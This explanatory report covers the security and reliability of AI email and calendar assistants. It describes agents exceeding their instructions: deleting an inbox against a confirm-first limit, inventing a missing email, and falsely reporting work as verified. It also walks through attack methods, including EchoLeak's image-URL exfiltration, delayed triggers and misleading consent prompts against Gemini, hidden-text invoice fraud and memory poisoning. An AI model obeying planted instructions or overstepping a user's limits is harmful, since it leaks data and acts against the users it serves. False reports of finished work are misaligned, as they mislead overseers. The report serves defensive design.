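# Designing safe, reliable executive-assistant AI agents for email, calendars and other systems

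## What an executive-assistant agent does and why text can redirect it

An executive-assistant agent is a large language model with access to a person's email, calendar and other accounts and permission to act in them. The model generates text one fragment (a token) at a time, computing a likely next token from all the text so far. Ordinary software around the model turns some of that output into actions, such as sending a message or moving a meeting. People give these assistants work a secretary might do, like finding out where a project stands or answering routine mail.

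Anyone who knows a user's email address can send them messages and calendar invitations. An assistant that reads these will therefore read text that its user neither wrote nor vouched for, and some of that text may contain instructions.

### Four requests

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) includes a case study of an email and calendar assistant. Four of its example requests show how much the job varies.

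| Request | What the assistant reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a project's current status | Recent emails about the project | Writes a paragraph for the user |
| Tell regular collaborators about next week's holiday | Recent meetings and emails, to work out who the collaborators are | Sends emails to a list of people that the request does not name |
| Reply to a message with the information it asks for | The message, then the user's other recent mail | Sends information from the mailbox to the message's sender |
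| Send today's schedule to the boss | Today's calendar | Sends one email to a person whom the request names |

In the schedule request, the user specifies where the content comes from and who gets it. The holiday request leaves the recipients open. In the reply request, someone else determines what the assistant looks up and then receives the answer, so the steps of even an honest version of the task resemble data theft. Only the status request has no effect outside the conversation. Steps that do have outside effects, such as sending, inviting, sharing, paying and deleting, are usually called consequential actions.

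### The loop

A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and ordinary software carries out. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the sequence, which runs as follows for the schedule request.

1. The software sends the model the user's request, together with a list of available tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts.
2. The model responds with a tool call, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write as `calendar.read(today)`. At this point nothing has happened to the calendar. The call is only text.
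3. The software recognises the call, runs it and collects the day's events.
4. The software sends the model the whole record so far: the tool list, the request, the model's own call and the events.
5. The model continues from that record with either a final answer or another call. Here it composes the message and calls `email.write` with the boss's address. The software sends the email, returns the result, and the loop goes round again until the model produces no more calls.

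*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes much the same cycle, with optional stages for fetching reference documents and for writing out reasoning before each call.

Only the software accesses the account, so it can refuse, alter or hold for approval any call the model produces. The problem arises at step 4. If one of today's events came from an outsider's invitation, the outsider's words are now in the same record as the user's request, and the model computes its next action from the whole record. Wang and colleagues contrast this with conventional programs, which have separate channels for different kinds of input.

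An incoming email can also start the loop, even while the user is asleep. For example, OpenAI lets eligible ChatGPT users set up tasks that run when a new message reaches a connected Gmail account, optionally filtered by sender or subject.

### What the assistant may do in an account

An assistant accesses a mailbox through OAuth, a standard that lets a person grant an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The application requests permissions called scopes, and the person approves them when installing it. Google offers separate Gmail scopes for reading mail, for sending it, and for managing drafts and sending. A broader scope, `gmail.modify`, covers reading, composing and sending, and the broadest adds permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Google Calendar has separate scopes for viewing and editing events, and a broader one that also allows sharing and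 permanently deleting whole calendars. Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope that meets their needs.

Products differ in how closely they follow that advice. xAI's *Gmail & Google Calendar* describes a read-only base connection for its assistant, Grok. An organisation's administrators can switch on drafting, sending, deleting, creating events and answering invitations. ChatGPT requests broader access. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* lists `gmail.modify` and `calendar.events`, which lets it create, change and delete events. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) points out that the Gmail permission rules out only immediate, permanent deletion. Since 28 August 2026, users on supported paid plans have been able to connect several Google accounts at once, so the same conversation can have access to both a work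 mailbox and a private one.

Scopes control an assistant's access only coarsely. The user grants them once for the connection, not for each task, so an assistant may be able to send mail while summarising a project. Scopes also combine some permissions that a cautious user would want separate. No scope on Google's Gmail list permits drafting without also permitting sending. Grok uses `gmail.modify` for drafts, and that scope also allows sending, according to Google's description. Only the set of tools supplied by the developer therefore stops a draft-only assistant from sending mail.

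### Prompt injection, 2022 to 2023

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, would abandon a translation if the passage to be translated contained an order to write something else. It did so even when the prompt warned that the passage might contain such tricks. The next day the software developer Simon Willison gave the problem the name that stuck: Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security flaw and no mere curiosity, because companies were already building products by gluing their own instructions to whatever text a customer supplied. (The phrase had appeared in a tweet that May, and Willison arrived at it independently.)

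In those early cases the attacker was usually the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker with no access to someone else's assistant could plant instructions in material the assistant was likely to retrieve. The paper named this technique indirect prompt injection, demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications built on GPT-4, and listed personal assistants that read and send email among the likely targets. Criminals have since adopted the technique. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported phishing messages that carry hidden instructions for AI assistants.

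For an executive assistant, prompt injection means instructions placed in content the model reads that make it do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, except that the model is deceived instead of a person. The user is unlikely to be the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that the assistant has the same access as its user, so users would gain nothing by tricking it.

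An attacker can write an ordinary sentence in an email that leads the model to write a harmful tool call itself. Software could easily strip out anything in the email that looked like a tool call, as Willison (2023) notes in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, but this sentence doesn't look like one. The software then receives a well-formed call from the model and cannot tell from its form whether the user or the attacker wanted it.

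### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Developers label each part of the record by its role, such as the developer's standing instructions, the user's message or a tool's result, and they train the model to treat tool results as information rather than instructions. But the labels are themselves part of the text, and no separate mechanism enforces them, so their effect depends on how the model has learned to respond to them.

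Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined what models have learned about these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each label in turn, then trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could pick up only the effect of the label. They then applied it to text that was labelled as a tool result but sounded like a user. In three of the models, the classifier put the probability that this was user text at 79 to 88 percent, which means the style affected the models' internal activity more than the label did.

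In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent at the lowest level of measured confusion to 70 percent at the highest. This is a correlation, but a separate experiment on chatbots suggests that the confusion helps cause the failures. When the team reworded imitative text to remove its style but keep its argument, the success rate fell from 61 percent to 10 percent.

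Models can still resist planted commands. In one of the same paper's tests, plain ones succeeded at most 2 percent of the time against every model but one. The reason is disputed. Models may recognise where a command came from, which would protect them however an attacker phrased it, or they may have memorised familiar attacks, which would leave them exposed to unfamiliar ones. Ye and colleagues think current defences rest mostly on memorisation, citing human testers who get past models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

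Researchers can also measure directly, without an attacker, how well a model separates instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025), following earlier work by Zverev and colleagues, takes 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs and inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction or the data. A model scores well if it carries out the extra instruction when it is in the instruction but not when it is in the data. The score describes a tendency, so a high score does not guarantee that the model will handle any particular email correctly.

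### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, a flaw in how some programs build commands in SQL, the language of database commands. If a program pastes a visitor's input, such as a username, directly into a command, a malicious visitor can type text that the database runs as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the username separately, so the database treats the username as a value and never as a command.

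Willison at first hoped for a similar fix, in which the model would receive instructions and data as separate inputs. One GPT-3 variant already did this, and injection through the data input still worked. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023, he considered a fix based on separate inputs extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture.

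The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has gone further and called the analogy dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, argues that SQL injection can be fixed by enforcing the database's distinction between commands and values, whereas a language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction to enforce. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. Engineers can fix conventional confused deputies, but David C expects some risk to remain permanently in language models. He advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to drop any use that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

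The analogy also fails in another way, which better models alone would not fix. A username never needs to act as a command, but users sometimes want an assistant to act on what it reads. The reply request is a mild case, since the sender's question properly determines what the assistant searches for. OpenAI warns users against a stronger case, the instruction to "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which lets whoever wrote the emails choose the action. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent and found that existing defences and benchmarks largely overlook them. Some defences score well simply because they suppress the outside text, which doesn't help when the task depends on it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, however, think it very unlikely that the choice and order of an email assistant's actions should depend on untrusted text. Both groups can be right, because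 Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' description fits users who give specific orders but not those who delegate the whole inbox.

### Attackers, errors and the kinds of defence

An assistant can also do harm with no outsider involved. It may misjudge who counts as a regular collaborator, or delete far more than the user meant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note the risk of accidental mass deletion by an assistant with unrestricted access to a computer's files. A cap on deletions helps with both attacks and mistakes, but a filter that catches planted instructions does nothing about a misread request. An attacker who fails can also rewrite the message and try again, so a failure rate that would be acceptable for honest mistakes may be far too high for a mailbox under attack.

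Published defences against planted instructions include training the model to disregard them, screening what it reads, limiting its access and the actions open to it, and having the user confirm consequential actions. Other defences make the assistant fix its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Willison's Dual LLM proposal belongs in this group because it keeps such text away from the model that chooses the actions. Developers can also track where each piece of data came from and restrict where it may go. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues regard training and screening as useful but without guarantees, and have more confidence in designs that prevent untrusted text from triggering any consequential action once the assistant has read it. Such designs give up some of what a general-purpose assistant can do. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds and found that none combined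 high trustworthiness with high utility (the share of legitimate tasks the assistant still completes) and low delay.

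## How hostile messages reach the assistant

An assistant reads text from many places, and outsiders can write to most of them. The places differ in who can write there and in what the user has to do before the assistant reads the text.

| Route | Who can write to it | What the user must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Message body | Anyone who has the address | Make a request that leads the assistant to the message |
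| Attachment | The sender of the message | The same, with an assistant that opens attachments |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who can invite the user | Ask for something that involves the calendar |
| Shared document | Anyone who can edit it or add files to the same drive | Ask a question that draws on it |
| Web page | Its owner, or the public if anyone may edit it | Set a task for which the assistant opens the page |
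| Saved memory | The assistant, using text from any route above | Nothing more, once a later request brings up the entry |

A hostile message can reach the assistant even if the user never asks about it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, searches a user's mail and files for material related to a question and adds what it finds to the model's input. A question about a project can bring in an outsider's email on the same subject. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, assume only that the victim will occasionally ask Copilot for something like a summary of recent mail. They call the attack "zero-click" because the victim never has to open the message or follow a link. If an assistant starts a task whenever a message arrives, the user does not have to ask anything at all.

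Documents and web pages can carry hostile instructions in a similar way. Mascellino describes an example that the security company Barracuda collected, a CV with hidden text instructing an AI screening tool to give the candidate full marks. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, says in *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* that an attacker can also plant a document in a shared drive or knowledge base. On the web, some early attackers only had to edit a Wikipedia article.

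### What an attacker can gain

The case study of an email and calendar assistant lists three goals for an attacker.

- **Leaking data.** The assistant passes on details of a corporate announcement before it is public. Security researchers call this exfiltration, the moving of private information to someone who should not have it.
- **Sending as the user.** A colleague receives a message from the user's own account asking them to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.
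- **Hiding or deleting messages.** The assistant moves an urgent notice to a folder that the user rarely opens.

An attacker can also profit by changing what the assistant tells its user. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained hidden text meant to make the assistant's summary include a false priority item about new payment details. An employee who trusted the summary would then pay the attacker. Because the employee makes the payment, this attack threatens even an assistant that can only read and summarise.

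### EchoLeak, 2025

In January 2025 Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built a working attack on Copilot and reported it privately to Microsoft. Copilot could not send email, so the researchers had to get data out another way, which Reddy and Gujral reconstruct.

1. Aim Labs worded the email as an ordinary business request to its human recipient. Microsoft's classifier, a program that screens incoming text for planted instructions, let it through.
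2. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the instructions in it. It wrote an answer containing a web address with confidential data inside the address.
3. Microsoft normally removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed one way of writing them. Because the address was that of an image, the user's software requested it automatically when displaying the answer.
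4. The software would load images only from approved sites. One approved Microsoft service, however, fetched outside addresses on request, and it passed the data to the attacker's server.

The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer. The victim would have seen, at most, a broken image.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It affected a product in real use, Microsoft's Copilot, which over 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024, but nobody is known to have lost data. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the attack became public on 11 June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it. Microsoft's changes included removing some links and images from incoming outside mail. The company also reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work, though this can make Copilot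 miss relevant information.

EchoLeak shows that an assistant can leak data even without permission to send messages. Copilot's only output was an answer on its own user's screen, but data leaked when the software displaying that answer made a request to the internet.

### The Gemini studies, 2025 and 2026

Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* summarises two studies in which the security company SafeBreach attacked Google's assistant, Gemini. In the 2025 study, the researchers put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and the subject lines of emails. When a user asked for the day's meetings, Gemini read them all but displayed only the first five unless the user asked for more, so the researchers could place instructions where the user was unlikely to look. The next request involving the calendar could then lead Gemini to show false information, erase calendar data or send details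 from emails to an outside server.

One of Google's safeguards against this examined what Gemini did immediately after reading an email and blocked anything unusual. In the studies, the researchers got round it with instructions that took effect only after the user's next request. Google then began checking whether the user had asked for certain actions, such as sending an email or operating a home device.

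In the 2026 follow-up, SafeBreach defeated that check by getting a user to say "yes" without knowing what it covered. The researchers wrote the harmful part of a message in a language the user could not read and kept Gemini from reading it aloud. They then added a harmless question in the user's own language, and Gemini treated the answer as consent to everything before it.

The follow-up also described a route open to more attackers. Gemini on an Android phone can read notifications, so anyone able to send the user a text or direct message could supply the instructions. SafeBreach used this access to open windows in a home, start a video call and write to Gemini's long-term memory. All devices on an account share that memory, so a message to someone's phone could affect the assistant handling their work email on a laptop.

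The attacks in both studies were simulated, and Google has fixed the flaws. Users can also block the newer route by revoking Gemini's access to notifications.

### An email that worked half the time

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025 as an attack on ChatGPT. The email looked like a friendly follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring, with a list of plausible chores. Part of it instructed the assistant to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside system, described as a compliance service. It also said the assistant had full authority to do this.

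In testing, the attack worked 50 percent of the time. The user in those tests asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might be relevant to the process for new employees. Such a broad request gives the assistant a reason to follow up whatever the emails mention, and the attacker's email was about employees. A narrower request might well have produced a different rate. OpenAI does not report the number of trials or any sign that a real user lost data.

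The example attack was also more successful than most. OpenAI says most attempts it knows of to extract secrets from a conversation fail because the model refuses. For the rest, the company built a check called Safe Url, which detects when information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and looks for another way to continue.

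### Why the attacks resemble social engineering

Social engineering means deceiving people into doing something harmful, usually with a plausible story. OpenAI says prompt injection has become more like this as models have become better at ignoring blunt orders. Deception may work partly because of role confusion, in which a model mistakes a planted message for the user's because it is written to sound like the user.

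Hostile messages are also hard to detect because real office mail is full of requests. To tell whether the restructuring email was genuine, the assistant would have needed information that the message did not contain: whether the meeting took place, whether the compliance service existed and whether the sender had any right to ask. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and says that programs which classify incoming text as safe or malicious do not usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind. A filter strict enough to stop every such request would also stop much of the mail the user wants handled. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting the damage a deceived assistant can do, much as a company limits the refunds a customer-service employee may give.

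The criminal campaigns of October 2026 were less subtle towards the assistant. They targeted the human reader with social engineering and the assistant with hidden text.

### Attacks seen in use

Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (July 2025) reported that criminals were hiding malicious prompts aimed at AI assistants in harmless-looking emails.

For much of the following year, though, the usual target was the security software that screens mail before anyone reads it. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, June 2026) reported that almost all the prompt injection Sublime Security had seen in use was meant to make AI security tools return a harmless verdict. In one case the company described, the attacker copied text from a legitimate newsletter into a scam email so that an AI filter might mistake the whole message for a newsletter. Such attacks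 made up less than 1 percent of the traffic the company saw, according to Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*.

Investigators can also mistake other uses of hidden text for prompt injection. In September 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters, a technique well known from injection research. The attacker inserted the characters into words such as "funding" so that conventional filters would not recognise the words. No AI assistant was involved, so counting every message with invisible characters as an injection attack would have overstated the number of such attacks.

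The first of the two October reports, which Barracuda published on the 7th, describes a single email with separate traps for the recipient and the recipient's assistant. The email looked like internal correspondence because the sender's and recipient's addresses were the same and it came from a public-sector domain with a good reputation. It gave the person a password-protected attachment, which security software could not easily inspect, and the password to open it. If the person overlooked the email, hidden instructions could lead the assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent in a summary. Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and reports no losses from it.

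On 22 October, Sublime Security observed an invoice fraud campaign aimed mainly at financial controllers. It published its report, *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, four days later. According to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), the emails carried invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The attackers posed as the target's own chief executive or co-founder, invented earlier messages in the thread and offered a 10 percent discount that was about to expire.

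The visible text was meant for the human reader, but the same emails also contained invisible text with a short instruction to forward the message and its invoice to an address that looked like the target's accounts-payable department. Because the address was within the target's own organisation, a rule that lets an assistant write freely to colleagues but not to outsiders would have allowed the forwarding. Accounts-payable staff might then have received the invoice from a colleague's account, making it look more credible.

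Sublime Security tried the emails on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some flagged the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent does not mention any assistant forwarding an invoice or any victim paying one, and he describes such attacks as still experimental.

The two campaigns show that criminals now write instructions for inbox assistants, but not that these instructions work on assistants in real use. The lack of known losses is only weak reassurance, since a company that paid a false invoice might never learn that hidden text had contributed. However, both reports come from companies that sell protection against these attacks.

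### Text the user cannot see

Attackers can hide text in an email because it contains more than a mail program displays. It has technical headers, and often two versions of the text, one plain and one formatted. Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint says in TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents* that the two versions were completely different in some recent attacks. A person may see the formatted version while the assistant receives the plain one.

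In the formatted version, Barracuda often found instructions in comments that mail programs do not display, in text styled to be invisible, in encoded data and in invisible characters. A user therefore cannot check what the assistant read by reading a suspicious message on screen.

Developers can narrow the gap by removing hidden elements before the text reaches the model, as Barracuda advises. This would have removed the hidden instructions in both October campaigns, but not the instructions in the restructuring email, which were part of its ordinary wording.

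An assistant under an attacker's influence can also hide private data in a reply, using characters that the user cannot see. The user may then read the draft carefully, find nothing wrong and send it.

### Memory poisoning

Many assistants keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or how the assistant completed an earlier task. Memory poisoning means getting hostile content into those notes. An ordinary injection works only while the attacker's text is in the record, but a single successful write to memory can affect later conversations, even if the user has since deleted the original email.

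*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system as a store S, a write function W that turns the current record into a memory update, and a retrieval function R that selects stored entries relevant to a new query. It assumes an outside attacker who cannot see or edit S, does not know which model is in use and cannot pose as the user. The attacker can only place content in emails, documents, web pages and other material that the agent reads during normal work. To do harm, the attacker has to trigger a memory write, control what the agent writes, and have the agent retrieve the entry later.

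The paper identifies four ways in which content gets into memory.

- **Direct instruction.** The agent reads an instruction to remember something and stores it as given.
- **Standing policy.** The developer has told the agent to save relevant or important information, and the agent judges that a statement in an incoming message qualifies.
- **Compaction.** When the record grows too long or a session ends, the agent summarises it into memory. The summary can mix outsiders' claims with the user's own statements.
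- **Learned procedure.** The agent turns a completed task into a reusable routine, which includes any step an attacker introduced.

A standing policy on what to save to memory is especially hard to get right for an executive assistant. The assistant should remember a meeting's new regular time even if the news came in someone else's email, but a false statement about company policy can arrive the same way. Dash and colleagues report that most current systems don't check an entry after the model decides to save it and before it is stored, and have no robust way to track where it came from. The agent later treats the entry as trusted knowledge.

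The study sorts attacks into six classes. Two use commands. One tells the agent to save something immediately, and the other, which resembles SafeBreach's second attack on Gemini, tells it to save something when the user next gives a common reply such as "yes". The other four use false facts, invented records of past successes, harmful steps in learned procedures, and claims repeated until they seem important. Some agents revise their procedures as they use them and count every run without an error as confirmation, so a harmful step can become more firmly established.

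Dash and colleagues tested attacks on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, with an average success rate of 50.46 percent. They counted an attack as successful if the store ended up containing the attacker's target instruction or a paraphrase of it. To cause harm, a later request must also retrieve the entry, and the agent must act on it.

Existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection. Many look for text that reads like a command, so they can miss false facts, which contain no commands. The agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were also easier to poison. This is a problem for executive assistants because much of their usefulness comes from remembering a user's contacts, habits and preferences.

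## Mistakes that need no attacker

An assistant can also do damage even when no message in the mailbox is malicious. It may act on a sentence that nobody meant as an instruction, do more than the user asked, get a detail wrong, or forget a limit that the user set earlier in the conversation.

### An innocent sentence taken as an order

Suppose a colleague emails the office manager and copies in the user, writing, "Please cancel Thursday's review and let everyone know." Later the user asks the assistant to go through the day's mail and deal with anything outstanding. The assistant may cancel the review, even though the colleague had asked the office manager, who might have checked the date first. As in prompt injection, the model may mistake someone else's words for the user's.

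Researchers have measured such accidents less than attacks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that test suites for tool safety and prompt injection use inputs crafted by an attacker. Results from these tests are a poor guide to accidents. Ordinary emails aren't written to make an assistant obey them, but a mailbox contains far more of them than hostile ones.

Memory can make the problem worse. When a colleague writes that the Friday call can move to four if Dana agrees, the assistant may save only that the call moves to four. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this authority collapse. The stored claim loses its source's conditions, so it carries more authority than it should. Researchers found it in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

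### A request carried out too broadly

"Clear my Friday afternoon" could mean declining invitations, moving meetings or deleting events, and the user may want to keep a dentist's appointment. An agent can complete the task and still do damage by taking extra steps that seem reasonable but that the user never approved. *Overeager Coding Agents* treats this as a failure of authorisation, not capability. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it.

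*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports a study of four agent products that used 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Products that let the agent continue by itself had substantially higher rates of unrequested actions than one that asked before continuing. When the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, the rate for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0 to 17.1 percent. The review suggests that the agent had been relying on that sentence rather than working out the limits from the task. The study covered coding tasks, but people also seldom include such a sentence when they ask an assistant to tidy a calendar.

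An assistant may also overreach when it cannot do what the user asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test in which the requested task is impossible, such as forwarding an email that does not exist. The model should report the problem, but an overeager one might write the missing email itself and send it. In real use, the recipient would then get an invented message from the user's account.

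### A wrong detail

Sometimes the assistant chooses the right kind of action but fills in the wrong value. For example, it might send a salary figure to the wrong one of two contacts called Alex, or enter a New York colleague's "3 pm" as 3 pm in London. Asked to cancel this week's team meeting, it might delete the whole series. Each of these is a valid tool call, so the software carries it out without an error message.

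Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, including changes to bookings and insurance claims. An agent can use the right tool on the wrong record, or give the user a satisfactory answer without changing the record, so they checked the records afterwards for missing, wrong or extra changes. Many failed attempts made valid changes and ended normally, so neither the tool calls nor the final answer reliably showed success.

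Some wrong details are guesses the assistant could easily have checked. Anthropic reviewed 886 everyday internal uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. It found 41 cases in which the model presented an unverified guess as fact, and 16 in which it reported work as done or verified when it was not.

Other details are wrong because they are out of date. If the assistant saves a meeting's new time without removing the old one, it may later retrieve either. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that memory stores that only add entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Revoking the contradicted entries kept accuracy up.

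A person who reads a draft before it is sent may notice that it is addressed to the wrong Alex. *Agentic Email* (2026) describes someone whose agent can only read mail and save proposed replies in a text file.

### A limit lost from a long conversation

When the record of a long task nears the limit on how much text a model can process at once, the software running the model usually compacts it, replacing the older part with a summary. The summary is meant to keep the goal, the progress and the next steps, but it may leave out an instruction about how to do the task.

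On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, posted that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had started deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete. It had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox but deleted more than 200 emails from her real one. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

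Yue attributed the failure to compaction, which the larger inbox had triggered. She said in a follow-up, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find but might have missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails. The compaction explanation is Yue's own, but a later experiment shows it is plausible.

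In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails, too many to read before its context was compacted. They told it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. The agent could delete emails without a separate approval step. The scripted user never gave permission and, after compaction, only told the agent to continue.

| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
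|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the limit restated | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted mail in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summary kept the user's limit, and in 28 of the 75 (37 percent) whose summary had lost it. The evidence is weaker than the number of sessions suggests, because all 100 continued from the same 20 summaries and used one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Restating the limit helped but did not always prevent deletion. In one session the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

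*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven models. They never broke a rule while it was visible, but after compaction they broke it in 30 percent of runs. In an analysis of five of the models, they never broke a rule that the summary kept, but broke 38 percent of the rules it left out. Chen used deliberately short summaries, and longer ones did less harm.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, which models often follow without being told. Most of the limits a user sets for an executive assistant, such as Yue's wish to approve each deletion, are of the more vulnerable kind because no one could infer them from general principles.

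In their wider tests, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17 percent of users' limits on average. Summaries kept limits more often when the user stated them late in the conversation, repeated them or marked them as important, but none of these steps reliably prevented their loss.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that the cause is rewriting the record, not shortening it. On coding tasks, agents did as well with placeholders for old tool results as with a summary. But in experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, keeping only the last five turns lost nearly every limit stated at the start, even though it rewrites nothing. Keeping the user's own words in the record seems to be what matters.

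Both teams therefore stored the limits separately and added them back after each compaction. Chen's version brought violations back to zero in the main tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model to pick limits out of the user's messages, and it kept over 90 percent of them. Chen also found that compaction did not weaken rules in the developer's standing instructions, which many systems do not summarize.

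### A summary in the user's place

Compaction can also broaden the assistant's permissions. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user. Any later check that reads the user's latest message to see what they have authorised will therefore read text that a model wrote.

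The team tested this with Progent, a published defence that writes a list of permitted actions based on the user's request. They had Progent write a new list for each request, because an agent restricted to its first list completed only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks, compared with 41 when it had a new list. In simulated banking tasks, they compacted the conversation, asked the agent to continue, and checked whether the new list permitted anything the old one had not.

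| What Progent read as the user's request | Lists that became broader |
|---|---|
| Only the request to continue | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, restated | 5 of 30 |
| The summary | 21 of 30 |
| The summary with the attacker's text removed | 9 of 16 |

The last row shows that the list still became broader in more than half the cases when the summary contained no attacker's text. The sample is small, and the main tests used older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

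In another test, newer models wrote the summaries. The user had given the landlord's account number, and a planted notice gave a different one. When the user asked to pay the rent, the list based on the summary allowed payment to the account in the notice in 290 of 320 cases, while the list based on the user's own messages never did. A genuine notice with a mistyped number might well have the same effect.

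Fei and colleagues also cite an August 2026 report from a Codex user, in which a summary had presented the assistant's own plan as something the user had authorised. In October, OpenAI changed the reviewer that checks Codex's actions so that it treats summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues propose giving such a reviewer only the user's original messages, while the agent continues to read the summary.

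### How small error rates add up

If each action is right with probability p, and errors are independent, then n actions are all right with probability p^n. At p = 0.99 and n = 50, that is about 61 percent. To get all 50 right 99 percent of the time, the assistant could make only about one error in 5,000 actions. Fifty actions is only about six of the booking tasks in Li and colleagues' benchmark, which take nearly nine actions each on average.

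Many real errors share a cause, so they are not independent. An assistant with the wrong time zone may enter a week of meetings an hour out, and one that has lost track of a limit may break it with every later action. Suppose an assistant has a 1 percent chance of misreading a request in a way that spoils all 50 actions, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Each action is still 99 percent likely to be right, but the chance that all 50 are right is now also 99 percent, instead of 61 percent. In the other 1 percent of runs all 50 actions are wrong, so runs with errors are rarer than the formula predicts but much worse.

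Researchers measure an agent's consistency by running the same task several times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines pass^k as the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, and credits the measure to a 2024 benchmark called tau-bench. The more familiar pass@k requires only one success in k attempts. Pass^k is more relevant to an assistant that sends real email, because a correct second attempt does not unsend a mistaken first message.

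Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at every task.

| Model | Average success in one attempt | Tasks right in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Opus 5 had the same 66.5 percent chance of success on every task, and its attempts were independent, it would succeed in all 20 attempts on only about 0.03 percent of tasks. It did so on nearly half because it could reliably do some tasks but not others. Qwen3.8-27B was far less consistent, solving 89 percent of the tasks at least once but only 11 percent every time.

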